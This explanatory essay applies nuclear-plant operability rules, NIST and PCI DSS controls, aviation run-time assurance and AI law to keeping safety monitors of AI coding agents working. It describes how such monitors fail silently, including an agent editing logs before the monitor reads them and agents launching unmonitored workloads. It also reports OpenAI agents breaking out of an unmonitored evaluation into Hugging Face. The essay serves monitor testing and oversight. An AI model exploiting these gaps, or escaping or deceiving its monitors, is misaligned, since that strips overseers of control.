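The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way to correct faults, and recommends against it at every safety level except the lowest. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals with AI inside cars. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors, and cases like the statue error, in which an AI component gives an inadequate output although nothing in it has broken. Under it, developers should specify and check their training data, support their safety claims with a structured argument, and keep checking those claims once cars are on the road. Yang and Wang take safety goals from ISO 26262 and AI-specific risks from ISO/PAS 8800, turn both into rules for the monitor, and revise the rules when the monitor misses something.

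Outside the car industry, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI systems, in 2024. It sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that existing safety standards can cover, technology that needs additional methods to show that it has the necessary properties, and technology for which no known methods are sufficient. The report also discusses using a conventional safety function to supervise equipment that an AI system controls, which is close to the E-Gas arrangement. A follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements.

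A language model that reviews another model's transcripts would be hard to place in the first class, because nobody can review its weights line by line as an engineer reviews the level 2 program. Developers could use conventional software for the parts around it, such as the code that sends test questions, keeps the error counter and suspends the agent. The older standards cover such software, so only the model's judgement would need the newer methods.

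## How nuclear plants decide whether a safety system counts as working

A company has to decide which parts to test before it can work out how often to test its monitor. For nuclear plants, the *Standard Technical Specifications* for Westinghouse plants, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear power plants, define a system as "operable" when it can perform its safety function and all the supporting equipment it needs can also work. The definition lists instruments, controls, electrical power, cooling and seal water, and lubrication, then adds "other auxiliary equipment", so a plant can't ignore a supporting part just because the list doesn't name it.

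A pump in perfect condition is therefore inoperable if it needs cooling water and has none. By the same definition, the coding agent's classifier would be inoperable whenever the log feed was empty or the pager had no recipient.

Most safety equipment stands idle until an accident, so the definition concerns what the equipment could do if needed. The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual for the agency's inspectors, has them assume that the accident happens. A plant can't count a broken pump as operable just because an accident is unlikely. An AI company that followed this rule couldn't excuse a broken monitor because its agents rarely misbehave.

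Staff must also consider what the accident itself would damage. In the manual's example, a pipe breaks, whips around and disables a pump, so the plant can't rely on that pump to deal with the break. A monitor that reads a log the agent can edit has the same weakness. It may pass every test while the agent behaves well, then fail when the agent misbehaves and edits the log before the monitor reads it.

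### The entry for one pressure channel

The US federal regulation 10 CFR 50.36, *Technical specifications* (eCFR), requires each nuclear plant's licence to include limiting conditions for operation, which set the minimum equipment for running safely. If a reactor doesn't meet a condition, the plant must shut it down or take a remedy that its specifications permit. The licence also includes surveillance requirements, which are the tests and inspections that show whether the plant meets the conditions.

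The specifications come from the plant's safety analysis. They must set a limiting condition for equipment that has to act in one of the analysed accidents, and for anything that operating experience or a risk assessment has shown to be significant for public safety.

One entry in the standard specifications covers high pressure in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water. The example plant has four channels, each with a sensor and the electronics that process its signal. A channel signals for a reactor shutdown, or "trip", when the pressure exceeds 2,385 pounds per square inch (psi). This threshold is 350 psi below the safety limit, which leaves time for the shutdown to work. Other plants may use different values.

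The limiting condition requires all four channels to be operable whenever the reactor is starting up or producing power. Fewer channels could do the job, but the NRC explained in a 1980 letter that limiting conditions generally require every redundant part to be operable so that a system can still work after any single failure.

The plant has to perform four tests on these channels:

| Test | What staff do | Standard interval |
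|---|---|---|
| Channel check | Compare the reading with those of the other channels | 12 hours |
| Operational test | Inject a signal as close to the sensor as practicable and check that every required device responds at the right setting | 184 days |
| Calibration | Compare the channel's output with known pressures and adjust it | 18 months |
| Response time | Time the sequence from excessive pressure at the sensor to loss of power to the grippers that hold the control rods | 18 months, staggered |

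"Staggered" means that staff test one channel in each interval, so each channel in a four-channel system gets a response-time test every six years. A plant can also set its own intervals under an approved programme.

The channel check is quick and finds a reading that has drifted away from the others. It may miss a channel that has frozen, because the pressure normally stays nearly constant and a frozen reading looks right. An injected signal would expose frozen electronics, but it may enter just after the sensor, in which case only the calibration tests the sensor. Similarly, a test record that enters at the coding agent's classifier doesn't test the log feed.

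If the operational test or the calibration finds the trip setting outside its expected tolerance, staff can't simply reset it. They must first evaluate whether the channel is working as it should. An AI company could similarly record a classifier's threshold and recent scores before restarting it, because a restart may clear both the fault and the evidence of its cause.

The four channels feed two sets of logic circuits, which open breakers to release the rods. The logic and breakers have their own entries and tests. The response-time test measures the whole sequence from sensor to rods.

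### After a failed or missed test

If one channel is inoperable, the plant has 72 hours to "place the channel in trip", which means permanently setting its output to signal a shutdown. Suppose the reactor shuts down when any two of four channels signal a shutdown. With one channel already in trip, a signal from any of the other three is enough. The broken channel thus fails closed while the reactor keeps running, but a false reading from one more channel would now cause an unnecessary shutdown.

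A plant that misses the 72-hour deadline has six more hours to reach hot standby, in which the reactor is shut down but still hot. The deadline is shorter when two channels are inoperable and less protection remains. The entry has no remedy for that case, so a general rule requires the plant to begin acting within an hour and reach hot standby within seven hours.

The 72-hour deadline starts running when a senior operator determines that the plant doesn't meet the limiting condition, not when the channel breaks. A channel that froze the day after its operational test could therefore have been useless for six months before the 72 hours began. Because the deadline applies only to known faults, the test interval is the only limit on how long an unknown fault can last.

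Equipment that fails a required test counts as inoperable, without further discussion. The manual requires a plant to find out why the equipment failed, rather than just repeating the test until it passes. If a pump test produces a strange reading and the cause isn't clear, staff must attribute it to the pump, not the measuring instrument. They may recalibrate the instrument and repeat the test only after declaring the pump inoperable.

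Even a good classifier misses some harmful examples, so engineers may be tempted to repeat a test when an AI monitor fails it. The company should therefore decide beforehand how many misses count as a failure, then accept the result. With the earlier limit of ten misses per 100 probes, a content filter whose catch rate had fallen to 85% would pass about 10% of the time. If an engineer ran three fresh batches and kept the best result, the filter would pass about 27% of the time.

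The rules for missed tests are much more lenient. A regular test can run 25% late without consequences, so the 184-day operational test can wait until day 230. If staff discover that they have missed a test, they can delay declaring the equipment inoperable for up to 24 hours or one test interval, whichever is longer, which could mean another 184 days for the operational test. The plant must reasonably expect the equipment to pass, and must evaluate the risk if the delay exceeds 24 hours.

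This seems too lenient for an AI monitor. Wu's assistant failed silently so often that its operator would have had little reason to expect an overdue test to pass. A missing result from a test that runs every minute should count as a failure almost immediately, because whatever stopped the test may have stopped the monitor too.

Between tests, NRC inspectors presume that equipment declared operable remains so until evidence suggests otherwise. The presumption rests on earlier tests, and operators continue to make rounds, read logs and watch alarms. An AI company using the same presumption should stop counting a monitor as operable when its last successful test is too old.

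The manual also allows no state between operable and inoperable. A "degraded" status on a health page can help an engineer find a fault, but somebody still has to decide whether the agents may keep running. At a nuclear plant, a licensed senior operator on the current shift decides whether equipment is operable, even if engineers elsewhere prepare the analysis. The shift crew must also know which equipment is affected. In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators didn't know this because the technicians who restarted their servers hadn't told them about the failure.

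### When a supporting system fails

One diesel generator may provide emergency power for many pumps, valves and instruments. If it fails, they all lose that source of power, and each may have its own required actions and deadlines. Following all those requirements at once could distract operators from repairing the generator.

When a support system breaks, the NRC specifications usually require only the actions listed for that system. But the plant must also check whether an entire safety function has been lost and, if so, take the actions listed for that function too.

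For example, a plant might have two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the reactor, each with its own diesel generator. If generator A fails, pump B can still cool the reactor using power from generator B. But if pump B is also out for repair, the plant can't rely on either pump in an emergency that cuts outside power. The plant then has four hours from discovering this combination to declare pump A inoperable, even though nothing is wrong with pump A.

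A dashboard that tracks each part separately could miss such a combination. Suppose an AI company runs two classifiers in different cloud regions. Classifier B is down for an update when the password service in region A fails, leaving classifier A running but unable to save its scores. The dashboard would show one classifier down for maintenance and one password fault. Each might look tolerable, but the agents would have no working monitor.

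Some supporting equipment has no entry of its own but still counts if a safety system needs it. NRC training slides give room ventilation and missile barriers, which protect equipment from flying debris, as examples. The need can change with the season. A pump room may require ventilation in summer, and some pipes need electric heating in winter. The NRC manual advises plants to periodically review any decision that a support isn't needed. An AI monitor may also need some supports only occasionally, such as a second log server when traffic is heavy.

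### Tracing what an AI monitor needs

A company can use the definition to decide which dependencies to check. It can start with the outcome the monitor is meant to produce and work backwards, asking at each step what has to work for that step to happen.

For the coding agent, the outcome might be that an engineer stops it within 15 minutes after it sends a password file to an outside server. The engineer needs permission to stop the agent, a working stop command and a page, which depends on the pager, the rota and the alerting rule. The rule needs a score in the results database, and the classifier can save one only with a valid database password. The classifier also needs its model file, its threshold and a complete, recent log record. The agent has to be writing to the log feed.

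If the company started with whatever its servers already reported, it would get processor load, free memory and uptime. All three could look normal even if the rota listed an engineer who had left the company.

Tracing dependencies could go on forever, since the pager needs a phone network and the network needs electricity. The NRC limits the search to supports necessary for the safety function and leaves some cases to engineering judgement. A practical rule for an AI company would be to stop where an existing check would quickly reveal the loss. For example, a power cut would stop the classifier from answering test questions, so its electricity needs no separate check. The database password needs its own check because it works normally until it expires.

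An entry for the coding agent's monitor could look like this, with invented intervals and deadlines:

| Function or supporting part | Check | Interval | Action if the check fails | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function: an engineer stops the agent within 15 minutes of its sending a password file to an outside server | A test agent in a sealed-off environment sends a dummy file, and staff time the response | Weekly, and after a change to any part below | Suspend all coding agents | 15 minutes |
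| Connection of every agent to the log feed | Compare the servers' list of running agents with the agents in the feed | 1 minute | Suspend the missing agents | 5 minutes |
| Log feed | Measure the newest record's age and the share of records with no command text | 1 minute | Suspend the agents that use the feed | 5 minutes |
| Classifier, model file and threshold | Score examples with known answers and keep an error count | 1 minute | Restore the last version that passed, or suspend the agents | 10 minutes |
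| Results database | Write a marked test row and read it back | 1 minute | Suspend the agents | 10 minutes |
| Database password | Read its expiry date | Daily | Replace the password | 7 days before expiry |
| Alerting rule | Insert a high score marked as a test and look for the alert | 10 minutes | Suspend the agents | 10 minutes |
| Pager and rota | Send a test page that the engineer on call must answer | Start of each shift | Page a deputy, and suspend the agents if nobody answers | 15 minutes |
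| Stop command and the engineer's permission to use it | The engineer stops a harmless agent | Start of each shift | Cut the agents' network access | 15 minutes |

The check in the first row tests the whole chain, much as the response-time test does at a plant. The checks in the other rows find faults sooner and show where they are. The program that suspends the agents should run separately from the monitor.

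These deadlines are far shorter than the plant's 72 hours because this company has only one classifier, with no other channel to fall back on when it fails. If the agent does something harmful once a month on average, the chance of a harmful action during an outage is about 10% over 72 hours and about 0.02% over ten minutes. With a second, independent monitor, the company could allow more time for repairs, as a plant can when three working channels remain.

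The entry covers only one kind of harm. An agent that hid a security flaw in the company's code would need a separate entry, perhaps with a different monitor. Nuclear plants have a considerable advantage over AI companies here, because their specifications come from an analysis of defined accidents and everyone can agree on a pressure reading. An AI company has to describe a harm precisely enough to test for it before it can trace what a function needs.

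### Keeping the list up to date

Sceptics could object that this method suits plants because their pumps and pipes stay in place for decades, while an AI company may change a prompt, a model and a log format in the same week. If a monitor had 20 dependencies, each with a 10% chance of changing in a given week, all 20 would stay unchanged in only 12% of weeks (0.9^20), so a list approved once a year would nearly always be out of date.

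The NRC specifications require some tests when the plant changes, as well as on a regular schedule. Each time staff remove the reactor's lid, they must measure how long the control rods take to drop before restarting the reactor. They must also test a bypass breaker before putting it into service. An operator that wants to run a plant permanently without a support system must go through a formal change process and update the plant's safety analysis report, according to the NRC manual.

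An AI company could go further and regenerate its list of dependencies at every release. Software makes this easier because configuration files name many of them, and a trace can record which services a test record passes through. The release system could compare the new list with the last approved one and block the release if a new dependency had no check. In the example with 20 dependencies, an average of two would change each week, so a ten-minute test after each change would take only 20 minutes a week.

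A generated list would still have gaps. A trace shows only the services that one test used, so it would miss the rota, an expiring password and any log format the test didn't include. An outside provider could update a model without announcing a release, so the regular tests have to continue. If an agent launched another agent outside the release system, the second one might never appear on the list. This kind of gap occurred in the monitoring of workloads that OpenAI's agents started.

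The cases described earlier offer some evidence for both views. One error spread to eight of Wu's scripts, and a new model name can remove filters in API7's gateway, which shows how quickly a change can break monitoring. But a deliberate violation exposed Wu's 67 empty checks, which supports testing a guard when it changes.

The nuclear evidence is less direct. The separate Part 53 licensing rules in the eCFR keep both limiting conditions and surveillance requirements, so regulators evidently consider this structure useful beyond the plants covered by the older rules. That doesn't show that the structure can keep up with software that changes every week.

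None of these cases includes a measurement of how many dependencies a regenerated list would miss. A company could measure this by keeping every version of its list and checking, after each silent failure, whether the version in use at the time included the broken part. If five of 22 failures involved unlisted parts, the list would have missed the broken part in 23% of failures, and the company would know which parts to add.

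## What security and AI rules require

A US nuclear plant's licence requires it to test its safety systems on schedule. Grid companies must have something that warns their operators when the alarms fail, and car safety standards set targets for detecting latent faults. The company with the coding agent has no comparable licence or standard. Whether it must check its classifier depends on general security rules, most of which predate AI agents, and on new AI laws.

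These rules differ in which monitors they cover, which dependencies they name, how often they require checks, and what must happen when a check fails.

### Verifying security functions and logs

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures called controls. Federal agencies have to select controls from it, and many companies use it voluntarily. Two of the controls deal directly with protections that stop working.

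SI-6 requires an organisation to verify that its security and privacy functions work correctly. It can do this when the system starts, restarts or shuts down, when an authorised user requests it, or at regular intervals. When a test fails, the organisation must alert people it has named beforehand. When it finds an anomaly, it must shut the system down, restart it or take another action it has chosen.

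SI-6 lets each organisation choose which functions to verify, how often, and whom to alert, so the same control can apply to a payroll server and a power station. A company could therefore satisfy SI-6 by verifying its login system once a year and never testing the classifier.

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, requires security and privacy functions to be verified at least monthly, with alerts to system administrators and security staff, according to Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)*. A month is a long time between tests of an AI monitor. The hypothetical monitor that fails silently once every 1,000 hours would be down unnoticed about 29% of the time with thorough monthly tests, compared with 8% with weekly ones.

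AU-5 covers failures of audit logging, and arguably applies to the coding agent's log feed. When logging fails, the organisation must alert named people within a period it has set. NIST says logging failures include software and hardware errors, faults in the mechanism that captures records, and full storage. A change that moved the command text to a new field might not trigger an alert, because the software would still write records without an error.

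After the alert, AU-5 lets the organisation decide what else to do, if anything. For example, it may overwrite the oldest records when storage is full. If the classifier is six hours behind, this could delete records it hasn't read yet. A stricter, optional enhancement requires the system to fail closed. If logging fails and there is no backup logging system, the organisation must shut the system down, fully or partly, or limit what it can do.

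Several other enhancements in the catalogue would suit AI monitors. One, for malware protection, is a synthetic probe, in which the organisation introduces harmless code that its scanner should recognise, then verifies that the code is detected and the incident reported. This catches a monitor whose alerts reach no one as well as one that misses threats. Another enhancement sets a maximum time that a process may run without supervision, which resembles OpenAI's plan to terminate workloads that lack adequate monitoring. NIST intends that limit for processes with predictable running times. An agent's tasks vary too much in length for this, so a company would do better to limit how long an agent may run without a working monitor.

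NIST's catalogue also warns that users with privileged access may stop audit activities or change the records. It offers enhancements that restrict who manages the logging and keep the records on a separate machine. A coding agent with administrator rights poses the same risk as those users.

### The payment card standard

Businesses that handle payment cards have to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card industry enforces through contracts. Its requirement 10.7 names the protections whose failure a business must detect. myctrl.tools' *Failures of critical security control systems are detected, alerted, and addressed promptly* reproduces the list of ten, which includes intrusion detection, malware protection, access controls, audit logging, the mechanisms that review the logs, and any automated tools that test security. A business therefore has to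 detect a failure in the process that reads its logs, as well as in the logging itself.

The requirement became mandatory for all these businesses after 31 March 2025. According to WithPCI, assessors must observe the detection and alerting processes and verify that the failure of a critical control produces an alert. Stopping a control on purpose and timing the alert would provide the most convincing evidence. PCI DSS requires "prompt" detection but gives no test interval for this requirement, so a business has to choose one.

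PCI DSS is more demanding than SI-6 and AU-5 about how a business responds after a security control fails. According to WithPCI's *10.7.3 Failures of any critical security control systems are responded to promptly*, the business must restore the protection, document when the failure began and ended, find its cause and prevent a recurrence. It must also deal with any security issues that arose during the failure, a step that SI-6 and AU-5 do not include.

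Suppose the coding agent's classifier hangs at 02:10 and the company discovers this in the nightly test at 02:00 the next day. To follow the PCI DSS procedure, the company would have to score nearly 24 hours of unread records and investigate anything suspicious. It would also need the time of the last score, because otherwise it would know only that the classifier failed sometime after the previous test.

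PCI DSS protects card data, so it would rarely apply to a coding agent. But its list of critical controls is not exhaustive, so a bank that relies on a guardrail to remove card numbers from customers' questions might have to treat that guardrail as a critical control.

### NIST's guidance for AI

NIST is adapting its catalogue to AI by writing overlays, which select and adjust controls for a particular kind of system. NIST (2026) outlined the first in January. It covers predictive AI and uses forecasting equipment failures and screening job applicants as examples.

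The outline's proposed controls include system monitoring, output filtering and fail-safe procedures, but not SI-6 or AU-5. NIST describes the list as incomplete, so it may still add both. As the list stands, an organisation would have guidance on filtering a model's output but none on verifying that the filter works.

Leaving out SI-6 matters more than leaving out AU-5. The outline assumes that an organisation already uses NIST's standard set of controls for moderate-impact systems. That set includes AU-5, so organisations would still have to respond to logging failures, though without advice specific to AI. SI-6 is only in the set for high-impact systems. For example, the U.S. Department of Education (2025) applies SI-6 only to its high-impact systems but applies system monitoring at every level. SI-6 is therefore in neither the assumed set nor the overlay, although an AI service that federal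 agencies buy through FedRAMP may have to meet it anyway.

In the outline, NIST suggests scanning for vulnerabilities at deployment, after significant changes to the model or its data pipeline, and at regular intervals. It also warns that minor configuration changes can significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The scanning schedule would also suit SI-6, so a company could verify its classifier at the same times.

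NIST planned to publish the first full drafts by the end of June 2026, follow them with volumes on generative AI, AI developers and agents, and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, the January outline was still the latest overlay text on the project's page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST had renamed the project because an executive order told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The volume on agents would be the most relevant to the coding agent.

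NIST has also studied the monitoring of deployed AI more broadly. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers. They found broad agreement that AI systems need monitoring after release, but describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology as still at an early stage. The report lists gaps and open questions, such as how often to monitor, and sets no requirements.

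Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its service is consistent, how it affects the people who use it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and what large-scale effects it has. No category is specifically about whether the monitors themselves work, but their report counts classifiers as components of an AI system, so a company could reasonably put a broken classifier in either of the first two.

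### Run-time assurance in aircraft

The aviation standard ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance, which uses a monitor to supervise functions too complex to verify fully. A complex function, such as a neural network that steers a drone, controls the aircraft most of the time. A simpler monitor checks whether the aircraft is approaching a safety limit. If it is, a switch hands control to a simpler backup, which might make the drone hover or land.

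Engineers then have to show that the monitor, the switch and the backup are trustworthy enough for the hazard involved, and they can rely less on the neural network. Level 2 of an engine controller has a similar role, but it responds by cutting the torque, whereas many aircraft have to keep flying.

The standard includes the monitor's inputs in the safety design. An input manager checks sensor data before the monitor and backup use it, because a monitor given the wrong position could report no problem while the drone crosses its boundary. The switch must also act early enough for the backup to keep the aircraft within its limits.

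Suppose a drone is flying at 15 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area and can brake at 3 metres per second squared. It needs 15² ÷ (2 × 3), or 37.5 metres, to stop. If the monitor and switch take half a second to react, the drone travels another 7.5 metres, so the monitor has to trigger the switch at least 45 metres from the edge. If the position reading is a second old, that distance grows to 60 metres.

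The coding agent's classifier has the same timing problem, but worse, because suspending the agent after it has sent a password file to an outside server doesn't undo the leak. To get the equivalent of run-time assurance, the company would have to turn the classifier into a guardrail. The backup could be a mode in which the agent can read files but has no network access.

### AI law in Europe and California

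The EU AI Act puts its strictest technical duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help identify situations in which the system may present a risk. A provider could reasonably treat a monitor failure as one of those events, but the article doesn't mention monitors. Unlike AU-5, it has no rule about what to do when the logging itself stops.

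Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure, and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but doesn't require them to use this method. It also doesn't require them to test their backups, so a spare monitor could be broken for months without anyone noticing.

The EU has postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. A main reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies were late with the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. Those standards could add the test intervals and failure responses that the articles lack.

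Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which they can meet by signing a voluntary code of practice. Signatories commit to safety measures that withstand attempts to defeat them, to monitoring after release, and to reporting serious incidents. OpenAI applies these commitments in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, where it undertakes to assess how effective its safeguards are and describes automated monitoring as one way to detect incidents. It doesn't commit to checking that the monitors are running or to reporting an outage. The framework is a public summary, so OpenAI's internal procedures may well go further.

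Under the framework, a long outage could still lead OpenAI to update its safety report on a model. OpenAI undertakes to do this when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the model's risks has been "materially undermined". For harmful manipulation, such as election interference, it relies more on monitoring after release than on tests beforehand. If that monitoring failed for a month, OpenAI would lose part of its basis for accepting the risk, but it would update the report only if someone noticed the failure.

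California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act comes closer to covering a disabled monitor. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, including a model using deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This definition might cover an agent that tricked its developer into switching off a monitor, but it would not cover an engineer's faulty launch script, even if the script left the same agents unmonitored for longer.

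None of these AI rules clearly requires a developer to detect and report that a safety monitor was down. Most of their reporting duties depend on serious harm, and California's exception depends on a model's deception, but a monitor may fail silently without either.

| Rule | Monitors covered | Dependencies named | How often to check | What must happen on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST SI-6 | Security and privacy functions that the organisation selects | None | At start-up or similar, on request, or at a chosen interval; at least monthly under FedRAMP | Alert named people; shut down, restart or take another chosen action |
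| NIST AU-5 | Audit logging | Record capture and storage | No test interval | Alert named people within a chosen time; further action is optional |
| PCI DSS 10.7 | Ten listed kinds of security control, and other critical ones | Logging, log review and testing tools count as controls | No test interval, but detection must be prompt | Alert, restore, record duration and cause, and deal with what happened meanwhile |
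| ASTM F3269 | The monitor of a complex aircraft function | Inputs, switch and backup | Depends on the aircraft's safety assessment | Keep the aircraft within its limits, normally by switching to the backup |
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 15 | None by name | Logs; backups are optional | No interval | No specific response to a failed monitor |
| California's frontier AI law | The developer's controls and monitoring, if a model subverts them | None | No interval | Report to the state if the risk is serious enough |

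### Whether developers should have to report outages

A reporting duty would give outsiders information they can hardly get any other way. The public learned of OpenAI's unmonitored evaluation because the agents in it broke into Hugging Face. If the agents had stayed in their sandbox, the lack of monitoring would probably have remained private.

The reports would also help developers, who need a failure rate to choose a sensible test interval. The most detailed public record of silent failures comes from one person's assistant. A year of reports from several large developers would let engineers replace invented failure rates with measured ones. Businesses that handle payment cards already have to record the duration and cause of such failures, so the paperwork seems manageable.

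However, a badly written duty to report failures could produce thousands of useless reports. A developer with 50 monitors, each failing once every 100 hours, would have about 4,400 failures a year, and automatic checks would catch most of them at once. The duty could also penalize careful testing, because a company that tested its monitors every minute would find more failures than one that tested them twice a year, and would look less safe. Some companies might respond by running fewer monitors, or by renaming some of them so that the duty didn't apply.

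Laws could also lock in the wrong methods. Rao and colleagues found few validated methods, and those can quickly become less useful. A rule written in 2025 might have required chain-of-thought monitoring, but GPT-6 Astra's reasoning turned out to be substantially less informative than that of earlier models. Detailed public reports could also show attackers, or agents that read the reports, when a company is unprotected and how long the company takes to notice.

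These are good reasons not to prescribe particular monitors or test intervals yet, but weaker reasons for having no duty at all. The grid's rule on alarm monitors came thirteen years after the blackout that showed the need for it, and AI companies are already running agents that can launch their own workloads. A narrow duty seems better than waiting. Developers would have to test their monitors using methods they choose, record every outage, and report the large ones confidentially to a regulator, which could publish totals.

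A duty to report outages has to come with a duty to test, because otherwise a company could avoid reporting by not testing. Nuclear plants have a version of this problem, since the deadline for dealing with a broken channel starts only when an operator knows about it. A regulator could reduce the problem by counting each outage from the monitor's last successful test, so that frequent testing would improve a company's record. A company that tested weekly and found a dead monitor might have to report a seven-day outage, while one that tested every minute would report a minute or two.

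The threshold for a large outage could depend on how much work went unmonitored. If a monitor for 500 agents stops for 40 minutes, the agents do about 333 agent-hours of unmonitored work. That is almost the same as the 336 agent-hours that two agents do if their monitor is down for a week. A regulator would probably want to give more weight to agents that can change the company's servers than to agents that can only read its documentation.

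The definition of an outage would also have to include cases where nobody attached a monitor. Otherwise OpenAI would have had no outage to report in its unmonitored evaluation, because no monitor had stopped working.
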